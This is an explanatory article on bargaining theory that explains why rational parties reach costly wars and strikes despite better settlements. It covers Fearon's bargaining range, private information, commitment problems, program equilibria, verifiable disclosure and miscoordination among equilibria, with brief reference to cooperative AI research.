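# Why agents end up in costly conflict when better settlements exist: equilibrium selection and bounded agents

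## Why a costly fight looks avoidable

In game theory and the economics of bargaining, a costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than some other attainable outcome. Strikes, lawsuits and wars are the usual examples. In a strike, the firm loses output and the workers lose pay. In a trial, both litigants pay legal fees, and a war destroys lives and property on both sides. The parties could in principle have agreed at the start to whatever terms end the dispute, and kept what the fight used up. *Information, fairness, and efficiency in bargaining* describes this as a difficulty for economists, whose theory assumes that people strive for agreements that benefit everyone who consents, even though mutually destructive conflicts are frequent.

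Foolish or malicious leaders account for some of these conflicts. Theorists have mostly worked on the harder question of whether parties who reason well and care about the costs could still end up fighting. This question also applies to artificial agents. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence does not automatically make an agent good at bargaining, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the worry that AI agents, like humans, will enter avoidable conflicts because they are uncertain about others' capabilities and objectives.

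### Efficiency, equilibrium and three small games

An outcome is efficient if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off. Economists call the full set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), which models contracts between two parties, traces the frontier by finding the most one party can get for each level of payoff guaranteed to the other. An efficient deal can be unfair, even to the point of giving one side everything.

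An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by deviating alone. Three standard games show how an equilibrium can be inefficient. In each, two players choose between two moves at the same time, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
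| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more here by defecting, whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried a game of this kind on two colleagues in 1950, for a hundred rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier to follow.

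| Chicken | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Stand firm** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken keeps the same four numbers but, as *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) sets out, reverses the order of the two lowest payoffs, so the clash is now the worst result for both players. Each player should yield if they expect the other to stand firm, and stand firm if they expect the other to yield. That gives two equilibria, which differ in who yields. Both are efficient, but each player prefers the one where the other yields. If both stand firm in the hope that the other will yield, both get nothing. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise. With these payoffs, each stands firm two times in three, so they clash in four plays out of nine.

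| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference between the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma above is that a player who abandons a cooperating partner gets 2 instead of 5. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) keeps the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0 and varies this one; once it rises above 3, the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Below 3, hunting stag together is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both players, but hunting hare separately is also an equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter catches nothing. At the payoffs used here, stag is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it. Two players who both most want to hunt stag together can therefore end up with 1 each just because they doubt each other.

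The Prisoner's Dilemma has only a bad equilibrium, Chicken has good ones that the players rank differently, and the Stag Hunt has a good one and a bad one. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) identifies the motive for the uncooperative move as greed in Chicken, fear in the Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The bargaining range

A two-by-two table offers very few outcomes, and most disputes have many possible settlements. For those, the standard starting point is a short piece of algebra by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, say a stretch of territory, and a settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB,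 both greater than zero. For sides that are neutral about risk, fighting is then worth:

- to A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which is p − cA
- to B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB, which is 1 − p − cB

A does better by settling whenever x is greater than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x, so it does better by settling whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war. These splits make up the bargaining range.

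The bargaining range has a width of cA + cB, the combined cost of the war. The odds p affect where the range lies but not this width, so a stronger state can expect better terms but has no reason to fight for them. The range is cut off where it would run past 0 or 1, but it is never empty. Fearon measures costs relative to what each side could win, so when the stakes are enormous, the same physical destruction counts for less and the range is narrow.

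In Fearon's illustration, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Neither should accept less than $30, and in whole dollars any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, the range would move up, giving A between $60 and $100.

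Some familiar explanations of war therefore fail. One is that war happens when both sides expect the benefits to exceed the costs. In the example, war has an expected value of $30 for each party, yet both would do better by settling. Another is anarchy, the absence of a world government able to stop states from fighting. Anarchy explains why states are free to fight but, as Fearon objects, not why they would fight when a deal would leave both better off.

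### Before the fight and after it

Historians often describe wars as wanted, meaning that leaders considered the costs and chose to fight because they judged the gamble worthwhile. On the conventional view, such wars are efficient because no settlement existed that both sides preferred. Fearon argues that this view confuses two ways of judging efficiency, after the fact (*ex post*) and beforehand (*ex ante*).

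Suppose A fights B for the $100 and wins. A ends up with $80 and B has lost $20. In hindsight the war was inefficient, because both would be $20 richer if B had handed over the $100 without a fight. The same is true of any war with costs, however pleased the winner is, unless the parties enjoy fighting for its own sake. B would never have agreed to that deal beforehand, when it still had an even chance of winning. But because war was certain to waste money, other deals were better for both sides than fighting. An even split, for example, would have given each side $50, while each could expect only $30 from war.

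The distinction also explains why victors' opinions are a poor test of whether a war was worth fighting. If A wins, it has $80, which is more than the best settlement in the range would have given it, and it may well be glad it fought. But the gamble was still worth $30 when A took it.

### What the result assumes

Fearon lists three substantive assumptions, and calls none of them particularly strong.

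The first is that there is one true probability of victory and that both sides know there is. Suppose war costs each side $20. If each feels certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Milder optimism only narrows the range of divisions both would accept. If the sides are equally confident, the range disappears only when each puts its own chances at 70 per cent or higher. Fearon argues that rational parties who disagree about the odds should still realise that only one figure can be right, and hence that some set of agreements better than war must exist. That may be true, but it is of limited help, because the parties can know that a good deal exists without knowing which one it is.

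The result also assumes that neither side loves risk. Risk aversion widens the range of possible settlements, because a risk-averse party prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when war costs nothing. Love of risk can eliminate the range. Suppose each side's satisfaction rises with the square of its share. War in the $100 example still scores 0.3, but a party now needs about $55 for certain to match it, and both sides cannot get $55 out of $100. Fearon compares a leader who loves risk this much to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) are less dismissive in *Why Are There Strikes?*. They cite work by Yang on contests in which people who seek risk, in the sense of giving extra weight to favourable chances, may prefer the gamble of a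 strike to a certain bargain.

The last assumption is that the parties can divide the stake. If the $100 were a single throne, one side would get nothing. Each side expects $30 from war, so both would rather fight than concede. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that many disputes are like this. States can add money or link other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. A coin toss for the throne would give each side the same odds as war and save each the $20 cost of fighting. Before the Franco-Prussian war, nobody seems to have suggested that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne rule in alternate years, but Fearon attributes this to convention and domestic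 politics, not to the throne being impossible to share. However, the loser of a coin toss would get nothing and could still fight for an expected $30. This may be why Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, thinks indivisible stakes are best seen as a kind of commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because someone would later gain by breaking it.

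The algebra also assumes that each side is a single actor who bears its own costs. A leader who collects the gains of war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses has a very small cA. If both leaders are in this position and risk-neutral, the range shrinks almost to a point. Fearon sets such cases aside to see whether war can happen without them, though he believes they matter a great deal in practice.

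### The same puzzle in strikes

Economists had met this problem long before, in industrial disputes. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks pictured a wage dispute as two curves. One shows the highest wage an employer would pay to avoid a strike of a given length, which rises with the length of the strike. The other shows how long workers would strike to keep their pay from falling below a given wage, which gets shorter as that wage rises. The curves cross at the highest wage that skilful negotiators could extract from the employer.

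A union will usually get less by striking than by threatening to strike. The employer raises wages to avoid a threatened loss, but once a strike has run for two weeks, no concession can recover what those two weeks lost. The union can then offer only to end the rest of the strike, which it has less strength to prolong than it had at the start. Hicks concluded that most strikes result from "faulty negotiation", typically because the two sides judge the workers' staying power differently, and that "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible." He allowed exceptions. A union that never strikes may lose the ability to, so able leaders occasionally call a strike to keep the threat believable, and sometimes the members reject terms that their own officials think are the best available.

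John Kennan, an economist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), observed that if a theory predicts when a strike will happen and how it will end, the union and the firm can use the same theory to agree on that ending in advance and avoid the strike. Economists call such unexplained delay the Hicks paradox (Fershtman, Safra and Vincent, *Delayed Agreements and Nonexpected Utility*, 1991). A satisfactory explanation therefore has to include whatever prevents the parties from acting on the prediction. Chun and colleagues recount that the favoured explanation for strikes since the 1980s has been private information, meaning something one party knows about its own strength, costs or aims that the other does not. Fearon notes that research on why lawsuits go to trial also turned to private information.

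### Two questions

When a bargaining range exists, both parties would prefer certain deals to fighting, but none of those deals is necessarily an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players likewise do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, yet cooperation fails because each player gains by defecting when the other cooperates.

In the simplest case, nothing prevents a settlement. Powell describes a game in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, both sides know all the facts, and neither can later go back on the deal. The side making the offer proposes exactly what the other could expect from war ($30 in Fearon's example), the other accepts, and nobody fights. Real disputes are more complicated, and the first question is whether a peaceful equilibrium exists at all. Private information that a party has reason to misrepresent can eliminate it,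 as can a commitment problem. These are the two mechanisms Fearon thinks can explain war between rational states.

Parties may fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium even when one exists, as Chicken and the Stag Hunt show. The same can happen in bargaining. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer model wage talks in which a union decides each period whether to strike. They found equilibria with several periods of strikes before agreement, although both sides are rational and know everything relevant. Powell doubts that such failures explain much about war unless someone can also explain why the parties would settle on the bad equilibrium when a better one exists.

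## When every equilibrium risks conflict, and what would change that

Nobody fights in the simplest take-it-or-leave-it game, because both sides know all the facts and neither can go back on the deal. Fearon's two explanations of war each drop one of these conditions. A party may have private information it has reason to misrepresent, or it may be unable to bind itself to terms it will later want to change. In either case, there may be no equilibrium in which peace is certain, even if the bargaining range is wide.

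### Demanding more than is safe

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost A 0.1. B knows what fighting would cost it, but A knows only that the figure is either 0.1 or 0.3. A demands a share, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war.

If B has low costs, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war and will give up as much as 0.6. If its costs are high, it expects only 0.2 and will give up as much as 0.8. A expects 0.4 from war and has two sensible demands, 0.6 and 0.8.

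| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.3 | If B's cost is 0.1 | A's average if high costs are 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | B accepts, A gets 0.6 | B accepts, A gets 0.6 | 0.60 |
| **0.8** | B accepts, A gets 0.8 | B fights, A expects 0.4 | 0.64 |

If B has high costs with probability h, demanding 0.8 is worth 0.8h + 0.4(1 − h) to A, which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.4h. This is more than the safe 0.6 when h is above 50 per cent. If h is 60 per cent, A demands 0.8, and war follows 40 per cent of the time.

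A knows that either type of B would accept an even split, but it makes the larger demand because that gives it more on average. Compared with the even split, A gains an average of 0.04 and B loses an average of 0.12. Their combined loss of 0.08 is the expected damage from war, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening and would destroy 0.2.

Fearon shows more generally that if A cannot learn what B knows, and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand usually carries some risk of war. (If war cost A 0.3 in the example, A would gamble only when B was more than two-thirds likely to have high costs.) The two sides in this model agree completely about who would win, so war does not require them to disagree about their relative strength. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin with such a disagreement.

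### Why B's word is not enough

A low-cost B cannot prevent the war by announcing its costs, because a high-cost B would make the same announcement. If A believed it and lowered its demand from 0.8 to 0.6, a high-cost B would keep 0.4 instead of 0.2. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and still demands 0.8. Fearon proves that this holds for any announcement that costs nothing to make, as long as A does not pick its demand at random. He allows an exception for parties that meet often enough, over similar matters, to build a reputation.

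Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier their secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria, because openness would have made Germany look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

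To be believed, B has to do something that a B with more to lose from war would be unwilling to copy. It could mobilise troops, sign an alliance, or make a public promise that its leaders would be punished for breaking. Many of these actions are convincing because they create a risk of war, which a B with more to lose is more afraid to run. Signalling can therefore raise the overall risk of war.

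Other information is too useful to give away, even to an opponent who would believe it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory and saw little need to compromise. Japan had much better intelligence and would probably have gained by correcting the Russians' estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

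### What a better procedure can do

Much of the danger in the worked example comes from A's right to make a final demand. Suppose instead that an arbitrator proposes an even split, and war follows only if someone refuses. A gets 0.5, more than the 0.4 it expects from war, and B also does better than war whatever its costs, so both accept. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) proves that a peaceful procedure always exists when each side's cost of war is the only private information. Each side gets a share of the prize equal to its known chance of winning.

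But A would have to be willing to use this procedure instead of making its final demand, which was worth 0.64 to it. The procedure also gives no more to a B that would lose little by fighting than to a B that would lose a lot. Fey and Ramsay show that this is unavoidable if war never happens. If one type of B got better terms, the other type could copy its behaviour and collect the same terms without any risk. So a party can gain from its resolve only in bargaining that carries some chance of war.

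Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and equals have even chances, so a strong side expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If war costs each side 0.05, a strong side will refuse any arrangement that gives it less than 0.6 on average. A weak side can always pretend to be strong, so a procedure that never leads to war must also give a weak side at least 0.6 on average. No such procedure exists, because the two sides would need 1.2 in total and there is only 1 to share.

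No other bargaining procedure would remove the risk of war, however many offers, threats or mediators it included. Fey and Ramsay rely on the revelation principle, which they credit to the economist Roger Myerson. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcome, in which each side reports its private information and does best by being honest if the other is honest. It is therefore enough to check whether any of these simpler procedures can guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay find that none can whenever the combined cost of war is below a threshold, which is 0.3 in this example. An outside power could keep the peace by contributing the missing 0.2. Above the threshold, some peaceful procedure exists, though the parties may not be using it.

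The classic theorem of this kind, from Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. Each person privately knows what the object is worth to them, is risk-neutral, and regards the other's value as an independent draw from a known range in which any value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so sometimes the buyer values the object more and sometimes the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if both take part voluntarily and no outsider puts in money, no procedure can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more.

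The proof is easiest to follow when both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value b gets the object whenever the seller's value is below b, which happens with probability b. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value b and gain the extra value whenever the sale went through. Buyers will therefore report honestly only if their expected gain rises with b at a rate of b. Starting from zero, that adds up to b²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also get 1/6 on average. But efficient trade creates a total gain of only 1/6 on average, so the procedure can't give both sides what they need without outside money.

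The overlap matters because if everyone knew that the buyer's value was above 0.5 and the seller's below it, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work. Fey and Ramsay point out that wars look more like this easy case, since both sides know that some settlement beats fighting. When only costs are secret, the even split works as the fixed price does. It fails when strength is secret, because each side's hidden strength affects what war is worth to the other.

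### Promises that will not hold

Now suppose there are no secrets. A and B share a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. War costs each side 0.2, and a war today settles who gets both prizes. A would win with probability 0.8 today, but only 0.3 tomorrow. If they reach tomorrow in peace, B will make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. Both would do better if A took 0.75 each day, which would give A 1.5 and B 0.5 in total. But tomorrow war will be worth only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to A, so B will offer A no more than that. Even if B hands over all of today's prize, A's total is only 1.1, which is less than 1.4, so A attacks.

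B would gladly promise more, and both sides would be better off if it could be held to that promise. Neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other here. Fearon's account of preventive war has this structure. In his view, a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack.

Fearon also describes how the rising state can avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. If B could limit its growth so that A still had a 60 per cent chance of winning tomorrow, A would get 0.4 tomorrow and 1.4 in total, and would have no reason to fight. B would keep 0.6, three times what it could expect from war. He suggests that the old European custom of "compensation", in which states that had gained territory let others gain some too, may have served this purpose. The declining state also has a commitment problem.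 If A could bind itself now to fight tomorrow over anything less than 0.4, B would concede that much, and A could wait.

The example depends on B's right to make tomorrow's offer. If A had that right, it could demand 0.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1.5, and there would be no war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition, under which even the most generous promise the rising side could keep would be too small to prevent war. This happens when the amount that side can secure by fighting rises from one period to the next by more than a war would waste. In the example, B's amount rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.4 a war wastes. If A's chance of winning fell to 10 per cent tomorrow, B could get 0.7 by fighting then, an increase of 0.5. B would never leave A more than 0.3 tomorrow, so A would attack today whoever made the offers.

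Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and bureaucracy, where a party in power may design an agency badly on purpose so that its successors cannot use it. He also finds it in disputes over sources of future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where a concession makes the other side stronger and so leads to further demands.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the attacker wins 80 per cent of the time and war costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake, each side will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.7, and they cannot both have that much. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders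 in 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems worse.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

A coin toss for a throne fails because the loser can still fight. This is one case of Powell's general argument that, however complicated a costly contest is, a lottery with the same odds and no fighting is always better for both sides. So even when the prize cannot be divided, both sides prefer some agreement to war, and the obstacle is that they cannot commit to it.

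Powell compares an agreement to draw lots with binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can still go to court. He extends the argument to parties who love risk, since they can gamble without going to war. That leaves private information and commitment problems as the two main causes of conflict. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats separately the case in which the parties have no way to draw lots.

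Powell thinks scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. Fighting shows each side what the other can do, so private information should run out as a war goes on. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Britain's path to war in 1939 is also hard to explain by ignorance. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concessions. They went to war after they became more confident about what he wanted and concluded that they could not live with it. This shows that something besides private information contributed to the war, but not that it was a commitment problem. Powell warns that the term "commitment problem" will explain very little if it covers every war that private information cannot. He adds that peace can be expensive. A state that would have to maintain a large army forever to deter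 its rival may prefer to fight once and remove the threat.

### Programs that read each other

A court that could enforce any contract would solve these commitment problems. Theorists have also asked what the parties could achieve without one if each could make its behaviour depend on the other's commitments. The clearest model is the program game, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea formally in 2004.

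In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If the second player submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If the second player submits anything else, the first program defects, and the second player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though they play only once. *Loebian cooperation version 2* gives this proof in a few lines.

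Agreements of the form "I will if you will" can leave each side waiting to find out what the other will do. The copying program avoids this because it only compares two texts and does not need to predict how either program will behave. The proof assumes that the players see the code that will run and that nobody can replace it afterwards.

Requiring an exact copy is also very strict, since an extra space in one player's program makes both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, and so respond identically to any two programs that act alike.

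Tennenholtz's method can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. He proved a folk theorem, the game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide set of outcomes can be equilibria. As *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises it, the players can sustain any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. In 2010, Kalai and co-authors extended this to commitment devices in general, and to players who act on a shared random signal such as a public coin toss. In Clifton's statement of their theorem, such players can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided each gets more than it could secure alone.

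The key step works as it does in the copying program. Each device carries out its part of an agreed plan if the other devices are the agreed ones. If one of them is not, the rest punish the player who submitted it by limiting that player to what it could have secured alone. Since the plan gives everyone more than this, nobody gains by submitting a different device.

With devices like these, A and B would not have to fight over the two prizes. B could commit today to leaving A 0.75 tomorrow if A commits to peace. Rival claimants to a throne could toss a coin for it, with devices that make the loser accept the result. But the theorem assumes that all players know each other's payoffs. Françoise Forges extended it in 2013 to players with private information, but her version covers only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about what they know. Binding contracts therefore do not help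 in the dispute between sides of unknown strength, because any plan that both sides would accept and that always avoids war lets a weak side gain by claiming to be strong.

### Proof in place of words

Lies about strength or likely losses from conflict work because the other side cannot check them. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if parties can prove what they know, they may reveal everything, including facts they would prefer to hide.

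Suppose a seller's goods have a quality of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller reveals anything, the price is 2. A seller with quality 3 does better by proving it and charging 3. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, and pay 1.5. A seller with quality 2 now gains by proving it, so silence can only mean quality 1. Economists call this unravelling. It works because at each stage the best sellers still silent gain by revealing their quality. Clifton describes the same process among rivals who might fight. The strongest reveal their strength so that weaker opponents will give in, then the next strongest do the same, and so on.

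The argument requires that disclosure is free, that everyone knows the parties are able to disclose, and that nobody can fake the proof. It also requires that the parties with the best news gain by sharing it, which may not hold in bargaining. In the first example, a low-cost B that proved its costs would face a demand of 0.6 and keep 0.4, the same as it expects from staying silent and fighting. Disclosure would prevent the war, but A would get the entire saving. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which the informed party has nothing to gain from the other side knowing everything, and finds that being able to show evidence can leave the informed party worse off in some equilibria.

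Proving one fact can also reveal others that an opponent could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 2 has either a strong or a weak army, and a vulnerable point in one of two places. Suppose country 1 would gain 0.1 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 0.2 from one on the wrong place. It would not attack on a fifty-fifty guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also find the vulnerable point, so it keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a demand that only a weak country 2 would accept, and they go to war when country 2 is strong.

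### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let a party disclose its information only to others that have made suitable commitments. In the example, country 2 would open its bases to country 1 only if country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point and to settle on agreed terms. Both countries would then have the facts they need for a deal, and country 2 would be safe.

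In their general model, each player submits a device that controls both what the player does and what information it reveals. If every player submits the agreed device, they all reveal their information to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others share information only among themselves and punish that player. They have to withhold their information because a player who knew it might be able to avoid the punishment.

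The proof has to show that no player gains by departing from the plan. A player cannot pretend to be stronger than it is, because the disclosure is verifiable. It can only refuse to take part, and it then faces the punishment without knowing what the others know. It gains nothing by refusing if the plan gives it at least as much as it would expect to get after refusing, given its own private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that every plan that meets this condition for all players is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium can give a player less. Because players cannot lie about what they disclose, Forges's requirement that nobody would gain by lying is no longer needed. The buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, for instance, could prove their values to each other and trade at a price halfway between them whenever the buyer's was higher.

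These results require a lot of the players, who must be able to prove exactly what they know to some parties and not to others. Their devices must be visible to one another and impossible to change, and they must share a random signal. They must also start with the same probabilities about each other's private information. The basic version has the same weakness as the copying program, since each device checks for particular partner devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore add a version with computer programs that respond to what other programs would do. It achieves a slightly weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a player could gain only a very small amount by deviating.

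### A peaceful equilibrium still has to be played

These theorems show that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that anyone will play it. In the program version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get a payoff above 1 by changing its program alone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) observes that research on these games has mostly studied their equilibria rather than how players might fail to coordinate on one.

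Players who both want peace can fail in this way too. In the dispute over the two prizes, war today is worth 1.4 to A and 0.2 to B, so commitment devices can support any peaceful division that gives A between 1.4 and 1.8. Clifton points out that even with excellent means of commitment and disclosure, parties sometimes have to commit before they know what the others have committed to. Suppose A commits to a plan that gives A 1.7, B commits to one that gives A 1.5, and each programs its device to answer any other plan with war. Either plan would have been an equilibrium if both had chosen it, but they fight because they chose different plans.

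## Choosing among many peaceful equilibria

The clash between A's plan and B's is an example of what Clifton calls miscoordination, in which each party acts sensibly given its expectations, but the expectations do not match and the result is costly for all. Miscoordination can happen without commitment devices, as in this version of Chicken, where a player who stands firm against a yielding opponent gets 4.

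| Chicken | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Stand firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a player thinks the other will yield with probability p. Standing firm is worth 4p on average, and yielding is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so standing firm is better when p is above 50 per cent. If both players think p is 60 per cent, a reasonable guess about a stranger, each expects 2.4 from standing firm and 2.2 from yielding. Both therefore stand firm and get 0, even though neither has miscalculated.

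Powell's doubts about coordination failures concerned parties who settle on a bad equilibrium, whereas these two players have not settled on any. Clifton separates the two cases, and thinks rational parties are unlikely to coordinate on a bad equilibrium when a good one is available. But they can miscoordinate just by guessing wrong about each other.

### How repetition multiplies the equilibria

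Parties who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which makes cooperation possible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 immediately. If the other player then defects forever, the first defector gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Defecting therefore brings no overall gain if the chance of another round is always at least 50 per cent.

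The folk theorem for repeated games generalises this. Take any average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of moves, and that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. (The commitment devices described earlier achieve much the same in a single meeting.)

In Chicken, a player can always get at least 1 by yielding, so the theorem covers every feasible pattern that gives both players more than 1. They could both yield every time and get 3 each. They could take turns standing firm and average 2.5 each. Or A could stand firm every second round while both yield in the others, which gives A an average of 3.5 and B an average of 2. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes each equilibrium as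 a norm that specifies what the players should do, how to tell when one of them has deviated, and how to punish the deviation.

Players who follow different peaceful norms can end up in lasting conflict. Suppose A follows the pattern that gives it 3.5, while B follows the one in which both always yield. Under both norms, a player punishes a deviation by standing firm from then on. In round 2, A stands firm, as its norm allows. B sees this as a deviation and stands firm from round 3. A's norm had both players yielding in round 3, so A also sees a deviation and stands firm from round 4. From then on both get 0, and each waits for the other to accept its punishment. Real parties would probably notice the problem and adjust, but each would prefer that the other adjust.

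### What the players would have to know

Reasoning about each other's rationality does not help players much in choosing an equilibrium, even when their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know they are both rational, both know that they both know it, and so on. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) recounts that in two-player games, this common knowledge only rules out moves that a rational player could never justify, then moves that could be justified only by expecting the other player to make one of those, and so on. In Chicken it rules out nothing, because a rational player could justify either move.

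Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what else the players would need to know. If each player is rational and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium almost by definition. The paper's main results concern players who have only a conjecture, which is a set of probabilities for the others' moves. If two players each know the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, their conjectures form an equilibrium.

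To prove this, suppose B thinks A might stand firm. B knows A's expectations and knows that A is rational, so standing firm must be a best reply to those expectations. The same holds for every move that either player thinks the other might make. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other, which is what an equilibrium requires.

The two players who collided in Chicken did not meet these conditions. If A had known that B thought A was 60 per cent likely to yield, A would have realised that B would stand firm, and would have yielded. Rational players who know the payoffs and each other's rationality can hold that pair of conjectures only if at least one of them does not know what the other expects.

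With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that they started from the same probabilities and their beliefs differ only because of what they have since observed. Examples in the paper show that none of the conditions can be dropped, although players may still "blunder into" an equilibrium without meeting them.

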